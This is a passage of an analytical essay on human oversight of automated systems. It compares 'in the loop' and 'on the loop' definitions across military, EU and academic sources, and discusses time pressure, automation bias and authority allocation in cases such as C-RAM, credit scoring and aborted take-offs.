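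Other US military documents still use loop language. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting guidance that the military revised in April 2026. The guidance describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and describes future systems in which AI would initiate them while people monitor. Israel's Iron Dome fits neither description well, because the system begins the process by detecting a rocket and recommending a response, but an operator must give the command to fire.

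Asked about the guidance, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Yet the US Navy says its Phalanx gun, first installed on a ship in 1980, can search for, track and engage threats autonomously. The official's statement can be true only if such guns don't count as AI, if their shots aren't "critical operational decisions", or if the sailor who switched the gun on counts as being in the loop.

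The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts have been discussing the elements of a possible agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and must report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

### The European guidelines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the same phrases differently in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

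In military usage, the power to override an action puts a person on the loop. The European group instead says that human command can include overriding a decision. Under the European definition, an engineer who helps design a loan-scoring program and then reads its monthly error reports is on the loop, even if the engineer cannot stop a particular refusal. The military definitions would put that engineer out of the loop.

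The European definition of "in the loop" is also looser in one respect. It requires the capability to intervene in each decision, which a veto provides. The wildfire operator with a twenty-second countdown could therefore be in the loop under the European definition but on the loop under the US one.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids this confusion by not using the three labels in its article on human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

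- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

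Either role can meet most of these requirements, whether the overseer approves every output or watches and occasionally presses "stop". The safe-state requirement fills a gap in the 1978 levels, which had no stop function. Article 14 requires a human in the loop in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control.

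The requirement about over-reliance is weaker than it looks, because an overseer who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong answer at the end of a long shift. Experiments have to test whether awareness helps.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products EU safety law already covers, such as toys. So there is no record yet of how well overseers perform under these duties. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

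### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

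If a bank's software refuses loans while an employee watches a dashboard, the employee may be on the loop but takes no part in any particular refusal, so Article 22 probably applies. If an employee must approve each refusal, the article may not apply. However, European data protection authorities have advised that token approval is not enough and that the employee needs the authority and competence to change the result. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would still count an employee who merely signs as "in the loop".

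In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A person's approval at the last stage does not necessarily make the decision human if a machine has effectively settled the matter earlier. Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model raises the same concern.

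### One gun under several definitions

C-RAM, a gun that the US Army first deployed in Iraq in 2005, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Accounts conflict on the operator's role. An Army publication describes the operator as certifying the target, which suggests that the operator approves it. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, and that humans contribute mainly through the initial programming.

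The table classifies the gun as Singer describes it.

| Source | In the loop, or the nearest equivalent | On the loop, or the nearest equivalent | C-RAM with a half-second veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force, 2009 | No separate definition | People monitor how the system carries out decisions and can override it | On the loop |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | The weapon needs a human command to select targets and use force | An operator can override the weapon | On the loop by definition, perhaps out of the loop in effect |
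| EU expert group, 2019 | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | A person can intervene during design and monitors operation | Either |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the targets | Operator-supervised autonomous: an operator can stop the weapon before unacceptable damage | Autonomous, and operator-supervised only if the operator can stop it in time |
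| Targeting guidance of 2026, as reported by NDTV | A person initiates actions | AI initiates actions and people monitor | Nearest to the second |

Both European labels fit C-RAM because a person who can veto each shot can intervene in every decision cycle, while programming the gun is intervention during design. Human Rights Watch calls C-RAM "automatic" rather than fully autonomous because it carries out a programmed response in a structured setting.

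Singer's version of the gun fires if the operator does nothing, so by that test the operator is on the loop. The disagreement in the table is mostly about other matters, such as whether half a second is a real opportunity to intervene and whether programming counts as supervision. A statement that "on-the-loop supervision failed" therefore means little unless readers also know what the person could do and how long they had.

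### Adding a person without designing the job

In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accuse lawmakers of a habit they call "slap a human in it". When legislators worry that an algorithm will make mistakes or treat people unfairly, they require a person somewhere in the process. The paper reports that more than forty US government policies require human involvement or oversight in algorithmic decisions.

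They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, such as Fitts's, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that adding a person adds the person's strengths and removes the machine's weaknesses. In their view, a combined system has its own problems; for example, the person may have too little time or information to correct the machine. They recommend regulating the whole system. They cite the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as better models, and the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

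Their catalogue of the roles that law may want a person to fill has nine entries:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adapt to unusual situations or counter bias |
| Resilience | Keep the system safe when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Spare people from being judged by a machine alone |
| Accountability | Take responsibility |
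| Stand-in | Show that someone has attended to human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

These roles need different designs. A person can provide friction just by taking time, so an approval step that delays a deportation order by a day may succeed as friction even if the official never finds a mistake, though it would then fail as error correction. A person in the dignitary role may need to meet the applicant, which does nothing to speed up an emergency stop. If a law requires "human oversight" without stating its purpose, nobody can judge whether the arrangement works.

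This also complicates the case against fixed roles, because an approval step that becomes useless for catching errors under time pressure may still leave someone accountable. That could be unfair to the person, who may take the blame for a decision they had no chance to assess.

### Whether to keep the loop labels

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should stop using the labels. DiNapoli says that it is hard to tell where a loop begins and ends, and that the labels set no minimum quality for human involvement, ignore the people who act earlier in the process, and misdescribe the relationship between people and machines.

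Adaptive cruise control shows that it can be hard to say whether a person is in or on the loop without naming the action. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, since they steer and choose when to switch the system on, but they are on the loop for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, which they only monitor.

It works less well for the "loyal wingman", an unmanned combat aircraft that the Air Force is developing to take general orders from a nearby pilot. Suppose the aircraft leaves its assigned mission to deal with a threat to that pilot. The pilot gave the original order, but nobody approved the new action. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, would say that a person who gives only the initial order is out of the loop, while others might say that person is on the loop. The more freely a machine can choose its own steps, the harder it is to list in advance the actions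 that need a human role.

The most serious complaint is that the labels don't indicate the quality of human supervision. An operator with half a second to decide can have the same label as one with ten minutes. DiNapoli would replace the labels with a standard of "meaningful human control" over developing, selecting and engaging targets. People could exercise that control at several stages.

There is also a good case for keeping simple categories, because they are easier to check. An inspector can verify whether a weapon will fire without a command, but may argue for months about whether control is meaningful. The US directive's own review process relies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a weapon is only for semi-autonomous use. The two-person rule for biometric matches is similarly easy to check. Simple categories also help to assign responsibility, since a system that cannot act without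 approval leaves a record of who gave it. A blunt rule is attractive for nuclear decisions in particular. In 2024, the White House barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The categories seem worth keeping as a minimum. A rule can require approval for a named action and also state the time, information and authority that the approver must have. Article 14 already covers part of what the approver needs, and the US directive requires an outcome, that an operator be able to stop a weapon before unacceptable damage occurs. Unlike the label alone, such a requirement takes tests with real operators to meet.

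### From rules to performance

Written rules record what a department intends, but its projects may not follow them. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

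The survey covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. The principles also came in a memo and were not binding. Still, the survey shows why reading a policy as a description of practice would be a mistake.

Full compliance would not show that a supervisory role works either. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had human operators. To judge the role, we need to know how often the operator faced a bad decision by the system and how often they stopped it. Human Rights Watch cites reports that twenty-two C-RAM systems made more than 100 successful interceptions. That figure suggests the guns could hit rockets, but it doesn't show how many shots an operator vetoed or should have vetoed.

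## Causal and computational tests for telling the roles apart

Policies and laws can label the same gun or loan decision differently partly because few of them define the roles exactly. Two groups of researchers have recently tried to do so, each with a different test. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask what a system would do if the person did nothing. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, ask how far the person's answers can change the result. The tests disagree about a very common arrangement, a screen that shows one proposal with "accept" and "reject" buttons.

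### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define each role relative to a particular decision process:

- A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution.
- A person is *on the loop* if the process always produces an output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override that output or the process itself.

"By default" means when nobody outside the process steps in. "Effective" excludes a result still waiting for a signature. The person in the loop is compared to a gate, and the person on the loop to a switch.

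Baum and Laux argue that level 5 (approval) and level 6 (a limited time for a veto) differ in kind, although they are adjacent on the ten-level scale, because the person at level 5 helps to cause every action, while the person at level 6 helps to cause only the ones they change.

A watcher who rightly does nothing therefore has no effect on the output. If the wildfire operator reads the new routes, likes them and lets the twenty-second countdown run out, the drones fly exactly as they would have if the operator had been asleep. Baum and Laux don't conclude that the watching was worthless, since an attentive operator would have stopped a bad plan. But a record of good outcomes doesn't show whether the operator was attentive or asleep.

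An operator who does substitute another route becomes a necessary cause of what the drones do next. Endsley and Kaber treat this substitution as a change in the level of automation. Baum and Laux instead distinguish a person's role in the process, which stays the same, from that person's part in a single outcome.

### Three timings of override

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop supervisor by when each can exercise control. A *synchronous* supervisor can change a decision before it takes effect. An *asynchronous* supervisor reviews the system's work later and can change only how the system handles future cases. For example, an engineer might adjust a loan program after reading its monthly error reports. An *anticipatory* supervisor sets limits before the system acts and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

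Anticipatory supervision is close to being in command. It is also hard to separate from ordinary design, since every design choice limits what a system will later do. Baum and Laux set three conditions for treating it as supervision rather than design: the person must be adjusting a live system, must be doing so for a specific use, and must be able to revise the limits in light of the system's behaviour.

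In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why this kind of supervision might suit AI agents. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader had to approve each reply, there would be little point in having the agent. But individually reasonable decisions can add up to a bad pattern. Over a week, the agent declines meetings for good reasons, but most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students important and would have objected to this pattern, but it wasn't visible in any single refusal.

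The proposed remedy is a written agenda that states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide unclear cases, and when it must hand a matter back to a person. The leader inspects the results and revises the agenda. The rules for handing matters back can put the leader in the loop for an unusual message while the agent handles the rest, so the leader's role changes during operation, on terms set in advance. But the agent would report the problem with the students only if someone had thought to have it track refusals by type of correspondent.

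### One driver, several roles

Baum and Laux apply their test to a self-driving car. The driver confirms each lane change, so they are in the loop for lane changes. The car reroutes around traffic by itself, but the driver can overrule the new route, so they are on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver cannot supervise the braking synchronously. If the driver can adjust how sensitive the braking is, they are an anticipatory supervisor of it. The car cannot set or change the destination without the driver, so the driver is also in the loop for the destination.

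DiNapoli used a similar example, adaptive cruise control, as a reason to drop the labels. Baum and Laux keep them and apply each to a specific decision. They acknowledge that which label fits depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. If the car decides to overtake a truck but needs permission to change lanes, the driver had no part in choosing to overtake, but the manoeuvre as a whole still requires the driver's approval.

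### Whether the judgment is independent

Two people in the same causal position may think in quite different ways. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension, whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the machine. If so, they call the arrangement complementary, and if not, hybrid. Either kind of judgment can go with either role:

| | Complementary | Hybrid |
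|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a computer's risk score alongside the facts of the case | A surgeon operates through a display that marks tissue boundaries the eye cannot see |
| On the loop | An operator watches warehouse robots and steps in on their own assessment | An intensive-care clinician can override a warning system that has shaped their sense of which patients are in danger |

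The clinician's case is the most worrying for supervision because the clinician has the power to overrule the system but has learned to see risk as it does, and so may miss the same patients. Baum and Laux say that effective oversight needs at least partly independent judgment, which this kind of dependence erodes. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree and leave the measurement to later research.

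### People as oracles

Chiodo and colleagues start from computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. One of its tools is the *reduction*, a way of solving one problem using answers to another. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring. If you cannot multiply but have a helper who can square any number, you can find 7 times 5 by asking for the squares of 12, 7 and 5, which are 144, 49 and 25. You subtract the second and third from the first to get 70, then halve it to get 35. Theorists call the helper an *oracle* because the procedure uses the answers regardless of how the helper found them.

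The multiplication needed three questions and more arithmetic afterwards, which makes it a Turing reduction, where any number of questions is allowed. A many-one reduction allows only one question, at the end, and the procedure must pass on the answer unchanged. For example, if your helper can recognise only even numbers, you can find out whether 7 is odd by asking whether 8 is even.

In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the machine is the procedure and the person is the oracle. This doesn't assume that the person is wise or consistent, only that the developer cannot predict the answers. A *real query* is a question whose answer changes which results are still possible. The person can also stop the machine at any question, but stopping does not count as a result. The number of real queries separates three kinds of set-up, shown here with a route planner:

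| Set-up | Real queries | Route planner | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage to stop the machine |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks one of several routes | Unclear output, too little time, a single judgment with no backup |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps with no fixed limit | The driver answers questions throughout, and the planner may end up suggesting a train | Unclear roles, fatigue, accumulated bias, many exchanges that change little |

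In trivial monitoring, the machine's result depends only on its input unless the person stops it. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, and involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Counting the questions can be misleading. Suppose a machine is trying to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers and asks whether the first is even. The answer rules out no possible sum, so this is not a real query. If the machine then asks whether the second number is even, the answer determines whether the sum is odd or even, so this is a real query.

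A fixed set of twenty yes-or-no questions is also computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, even though a driver can answer the questions but can't read the whole list. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people are not abstract oracles, and the classification measures only what a person's answers could change.

The last column of the table is less certain than the rest. The list of failures comes from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, supplemented by published research. The links between these failures and the three set-ups are expectations based on reasoning, not on counts of actual failures.

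Their example of endpoint action is the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019. The alarm sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location, and a guard checked the wrong attic. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. An unclear message is one of the failures they expect from this set-up, but they also blame poor training and a manager who could not be reached.

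Their example of trivial monitoring fits less well. They put the safety driver in a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in this class, but that driver could steer as well as brake. Steering can change where the car goes, which is more than stopping a computation.

### Responsibility against explainability

Chiodo and colleagues generally favour involved interaction. Each real query makes the machine put some of its work into terms a person can understand, and many queries together break one opaque computation into smaller pieces. But the machine's questions also change how the person sees the case, and the person's answers change what the machine does next, so after a bad result it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused it. In the other two set-ups, the person's part is easy to identify but the machine's work is harder to explain. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between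 responsibility and explainability unavoidable.

The tendency seems plausible, but the paper does not prove that it is unavoidable. The machine in the paper's model is deterministic, so an investigator with a full log could change one answer and run the machine again to see whether that answer affected what the machine did. But nobody can rerun the person, who might have answered later questions differently.

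Chiodo and colleagues also worry that the person will take the blame for failures outside that person's control, and suggest that courts learn from British asbestos cases. Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, had often worked for several employers, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer. The courts held liable each employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to how long the worker had been employed there.

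### An approval that expires

Suppose the wildfire operator has an "approve" button, but the software treats twenty seconds of silence as consent. By Baum and Laux's test, the operator is on the loop despite the button, because the drones will get their new routes even if the operator does nothing. Pressing the button only sends the routes sooner. If silence counted as refusal, the operator would be in the loop.

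The test gives an exact answer only if the description of the decision includes its deadline. The wildfire case allows three minutes. If the system waited ten minutes before treating silence as consent, the drones would get new routes in time only if the operator acted. The operator would be a gate for "new routes within three minutes" and a switch for "new routes eventually".

Chiodo and colleagues would class all these versions as trivial monitoring, because the operator can only let the plan through or stop it. Their model merges levels 5 and 6, which Baum and Laux say differ in kind. Baum and Laux's test is more useful for predicting what happens when the operator is distracted, while Chiodo and colleagues' test is better at identifying the problem that arises when an attentive operator dislikes the only plan on offer. If a rejection made the software produce a different plan, asking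 the operator would become a real query.

### The reviewer who signs everything

Baum and Laux count even a token approver as in the loop, so they separately define a *human overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. This definition excludes the reviewer who signs everything, but Baum and Laux don't specify how large a reduction counts as substantial. They also argue that well-designed on-the-loop supervision, of the kind Article 14 requires, may protect people better than a token approval.

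Chiodo and colleagues' formal test does not handle this reviewer well. They argue that the lenders in the SCHUFA case had an endpoint action but slipped back into trivial monitoring by simply applying the credit score. But their definition of a real query depends on the answers a person could give, and the lenders could have decided differently, so only evidence of how the lenders behaved can show that they slipped back.

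The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looks at the reviewer's behaviour. Its report on automated recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a hiring manager who uses a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. Under the causal test, however, the manager is a gate for both red and green candidates if nobody can be rejected or advanced without the manager's click.

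The regulator often saw evidence of this pattern, although most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. It also says that helping to design a tool does not count as involvement in the tool's later decisions.

### One case in a hundred

Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a month and an employee reviews one in every hundred. If the lender sends the decision letters before the review, the employee is an asynchronous supervisor. If the software holds each sampled case until the employee signs it, the employee is in the loop for 100 decisions and has no part in the other 9,900. In this second case, neither of Baum and Laux's definitions fits the process as a whole, because some outputs need the employee and others don't. The same is true of any system that requires approval only for low-confidence outputs.

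The lender might instead hold all 10,000 letters until the employee has read the sample and signed off the whole batch. Every letter then needs the employee's approval before it goes out, including the 9,900 that nobody has read. Baum and Laux describe review before a batch is released as synchronous supervision with a delay. But if the batch cannot go out without a signature, the employee is in the loop under their own rule about mandatory sign-offs. Their description fits only a batch that goes out on schedule unless someone objects.

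Sampling can reveal a common fault without protecting most of the people it affects. If the software gets 5 percent of decisions wrong and the employee recognises every error they see, checking a random sample of 100 decisions has a better than 99 percent chance of catching at least one error. If the error rate is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 percent. In recruitment, the ICO expects either meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate or the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

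### One person in two roles

The wildfire operator can both approve new routes and watch the drones fly them, but Baum and Laux see a conflict between the two roles. A person who must act for a process to work is part of that process, and may lack the critical distance to supervise it well. For example, an operator who has just approved a route may be slow to question it.

They suggest making an independent overseer responsible for wider patterns, or designing the system to show the operator where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of one patient's scan and reports patterns of error to people who can suspend or retrain the system. But adding people can make responsibility diffuse. When they tried their framework on a hiring system, they found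 this risk between its two designated overseers.

### What an exact label leaves out

Wilson and colleagues object that control of the default is only one of many dimensions, including how the person's information overlaps with the machine's and when the person enters the process. Baum and Laux concede part of this by adding a second dimension and a separate definition of an overseer.

The causal test is still useful for a single decision. An inspector who has specified the decision and its deadline can usually tell from the system's design whether that decision can go ahead without a person. But a list of such answers does not describe a whole system. For the self-driving car, the test gives at least four answers, and they don't show whether one driver can handle all those roles at once.

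The answers also stay the same when conditions change. An operator who must approve new routes is a gate during a routine flight and remains one when a battery fails while a light aircraft is crossing the survey area. Any argument that the role fails in the emergency must therefore be based on something other than the definition.

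## The theoretical case against fixed roles

A supervisor can keep the same role while becoming less able to perform it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators are usually left to monitor the machine and take over when something abnormal happens, so they have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

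### Out of practice when it matters

Operators usually take over because something is wrong with the process, so they have to do something unusual. Bainbridge argued that an operator at that moment needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to leave the operator less skilled and busier.

An experienced operator working by hand can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. An operator's sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner after taking over. They can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction, and each further correction adds to the workload.

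Operators also lose knowledge they don't use. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge described a concern that supervisors at the time, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills their successors would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs time to understand what a process is doing before taking control, and a supervisor who has to act immediately doesn't have that time. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.

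Monitoring is also difficult. In the laboratory studies that Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

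Approvers have a related problem. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and may have no good basis for that if the computer was meant to make up for poor human judgment. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" for monitors, and the same difficulty applies to people who must approve decisions.

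She still did not reject fixed roles, but thought the right arrangement depended on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. To preserve operators' skills, she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that seems unrealistic.

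Her argument also counts against some alternatives to fixed roles, such as switching to manual control in an emergency, which leaves the same unpractised operator running the plant.

### The argument in premises

The general case against fixed roles has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each supervisory role requires a certain amount of time, information and attention.
2. Stress conditions change how much of these the supervisor has.
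3. Designers cannot list all such changes in advance.
4. Therefore no role that designers fix in advance is best throughout.

The two main roles make different demands, so a shortage of time or attention affects them differently. An approver has to attend to every action, but the system waits for an answer. An overrider can ignore the good actions but has to notice a bad one and stop it before the veto window closes.

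Few dispute that stress creates such shortages. In *SoK*, a study of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe an electricity-grid operator who faces time pressure, alert fatigue and incomplete information at once, and whose readings from remote equipment may also be degraded. They add that critical infrastructure industries built their safeguards on the assumption that decisions happen at a human pace, an assumption that advanced AI undermines.

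The premise about designers comes from *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005). Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues that many systems are only partly automatic because nobody can foresee every event in a system's lifetime. People have to be on site to handle situations the designers did not anticipate, in effect completing the design.

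David Woods and Sidney Dekker criticised the idea that a machine can simply take over a person's task. Woods calls systems "brittle" if they work well within the conditions their designers planned for but fail suddenly at the edge of those conditions. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, he applied the word to aviation's model of safety, arguing that pilots' skills were eroding. Bainbridge's paper suggests that such failures can be sudden because automatic control compensates for a developing fault, which hides the trend until the fault is beyond control. The supervisor then has to deal with a problem that is already large.

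However, the conclusion doesn't quite follow without a further premise, that new conditions sometimes change which role works best. Stress could make every role work less well while the best one stays the same. For example, an airbag shouldn't wait for the driver's approval, whatever the traffic. Even if no fixed role is always best, a fixed role could still do better overall than a system that keeps switching.

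Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives an everyday example of the ranking changing. Airline pilots usually handle both horizontal and vertical navigation during take-off. In the climb they may leave vertical navigation to the automation, and in the cruise they often leave both. During descent they may take one back. If designers had to assign each function permanently to either the pilots or the automation, they would have four possible designs, none of them practical. But the example only shows that one role won't do for the whole flight. Because the phases of a flight are predictable, a designer could still set the sequence of roles in advance.

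### Who should decide to abort a take-off

Inagaki's best-known argument concerns engine failure during take-off. If an alert signals a failure while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot may have only one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or to take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is that the pilot should stop below V1, a speed calculated for each take-off, and continue at or above it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the published stopping distances assume that, at V1, the pilot takes the first action to stop, so the aircraft can run off the end of the runway if the pilot decides to stop later.

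The rule is simple but difficult to apply. In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can hesitate or misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms. The losses from wrong and late decisions vary with the circumstances. The model compares the expected loss under different holders of authority, given that an alert has sounded.

Inagaki proved from these assumptions that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. Far below V1, the pilot should have it. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, who should have it depends on the situation.

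A simplified reconstruction, which does not use Inagaki's own equations, shows why. Suppose the aircraft is still below V1 and the computer would stop it immediately after any alert. Let:

- *p* be the probability that the alert is genuine;
- *q* be the probability that the pilot stops in time when it is genuine;
- *r* be the probability that the pilot stops needlessly when it is false;
- *L* be the cost of failing to stop in time;
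- *F* be the cost of a needless stop.

The computer loses only when the alert is false, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. The pilot can lose in two ways, by being late after a genuine alert or by stopping after a false one. The pilot's expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*rF*. The computer is therefore the better choice when

*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*F*.

The left side is the loss from the pilot responding too late, and the right side is the loss the pilot avoids by recognising false alerts. As time runs out, *q* falls and the left side grows. A less reliable alert lowers *p*, which shrinks the left side and increases the right. The table uses invented values, with *L* = 100, *F* = 20 and *r* = 0.3.

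| Situation | *p* | *q* | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss | Better authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time, reliable alert | 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Pilot |
| Almost no time, reliable alert | 0.9 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 18.6 | Computer |
| Almost no time, unreliable alert | 0.1 | 0.80 | 18.0 | 7.4 | Pilot |

Time pressure alone does not justify giving the decision to the computer. In the last row the pilot has no more time than in the row above, but most alerts are false, so an automatic stop would usually be a mistake. The reconstruction leaves out two effects of approaching V1. A needless stop becomes more dangerous, which favours leaving the decision to the pilot, but the pilot also becomes less likely to recognise a false alert, which favours the computer.

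Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) relate Inagaki's model to an analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman that was based only on the accuracy of the person and the machine. Inagaki's model also includes the time available. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, had already reached a similar result for large industrial systems, using a model in which operators sometimes distrust the warning system.

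The proof covers only part of the real problem. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, reported figures from US training material on about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Crews aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those aborted take-offs led to a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21 percent of the 97 involved an engine failure. A computer with authority only over engine alerts would have played no part in most of the other cases, unless the crew had mistaken another problem for a failed engine.

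Changing the display is a less drastic remedy than moving authority. The words "engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to translate the message under extreme time pressure. Inagaki showed that a pilot who keeps authority throughout needs a display that supports the decision directly, and suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. The proof is therefore partly a criticism of the existing display, although he and his colleagues later found in experiments that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than with trading authority.

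### Warning the driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) apply the same kind of reasoning to cars in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, and they do give their equations. In their example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. The computer can either sound a warning, which leaves the driver in charge, or apply the brakes itself.

A warning prevents a crash only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver responds. If the computer's two detections fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the three probabilities. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, that chance is about 66 percent. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to respond, so its chance of success is about 94 percent.

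If the computer wrongly detects danger on a clear road, both systems are equally likely to intervene. A needless warning mainly annoys the driver and may teach them to distrust the system, but needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. The designers could reduce false alarms by having the computer collect more information before it acts. That would leave the driver less time to respond to a warning, so making the alarm more reliable can make human control less practical.

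The better arrangement can also depend on what the designers want to optimise. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. He and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-level scale while varying the reliability of the operators and the automation. Level 6, in which the operator has a limited time to veto, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, in which the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the best results for mental workload.

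### A queue and a veto window

A small model with illustrative numbers can show how the ranking of approval and override reverses. A system proposes actions, and 2 percent of them are errors that each cause a loss of 1,000. Without supervision, the average loss from errors is 20 per action. Each minute of delay adds a loss of 1.

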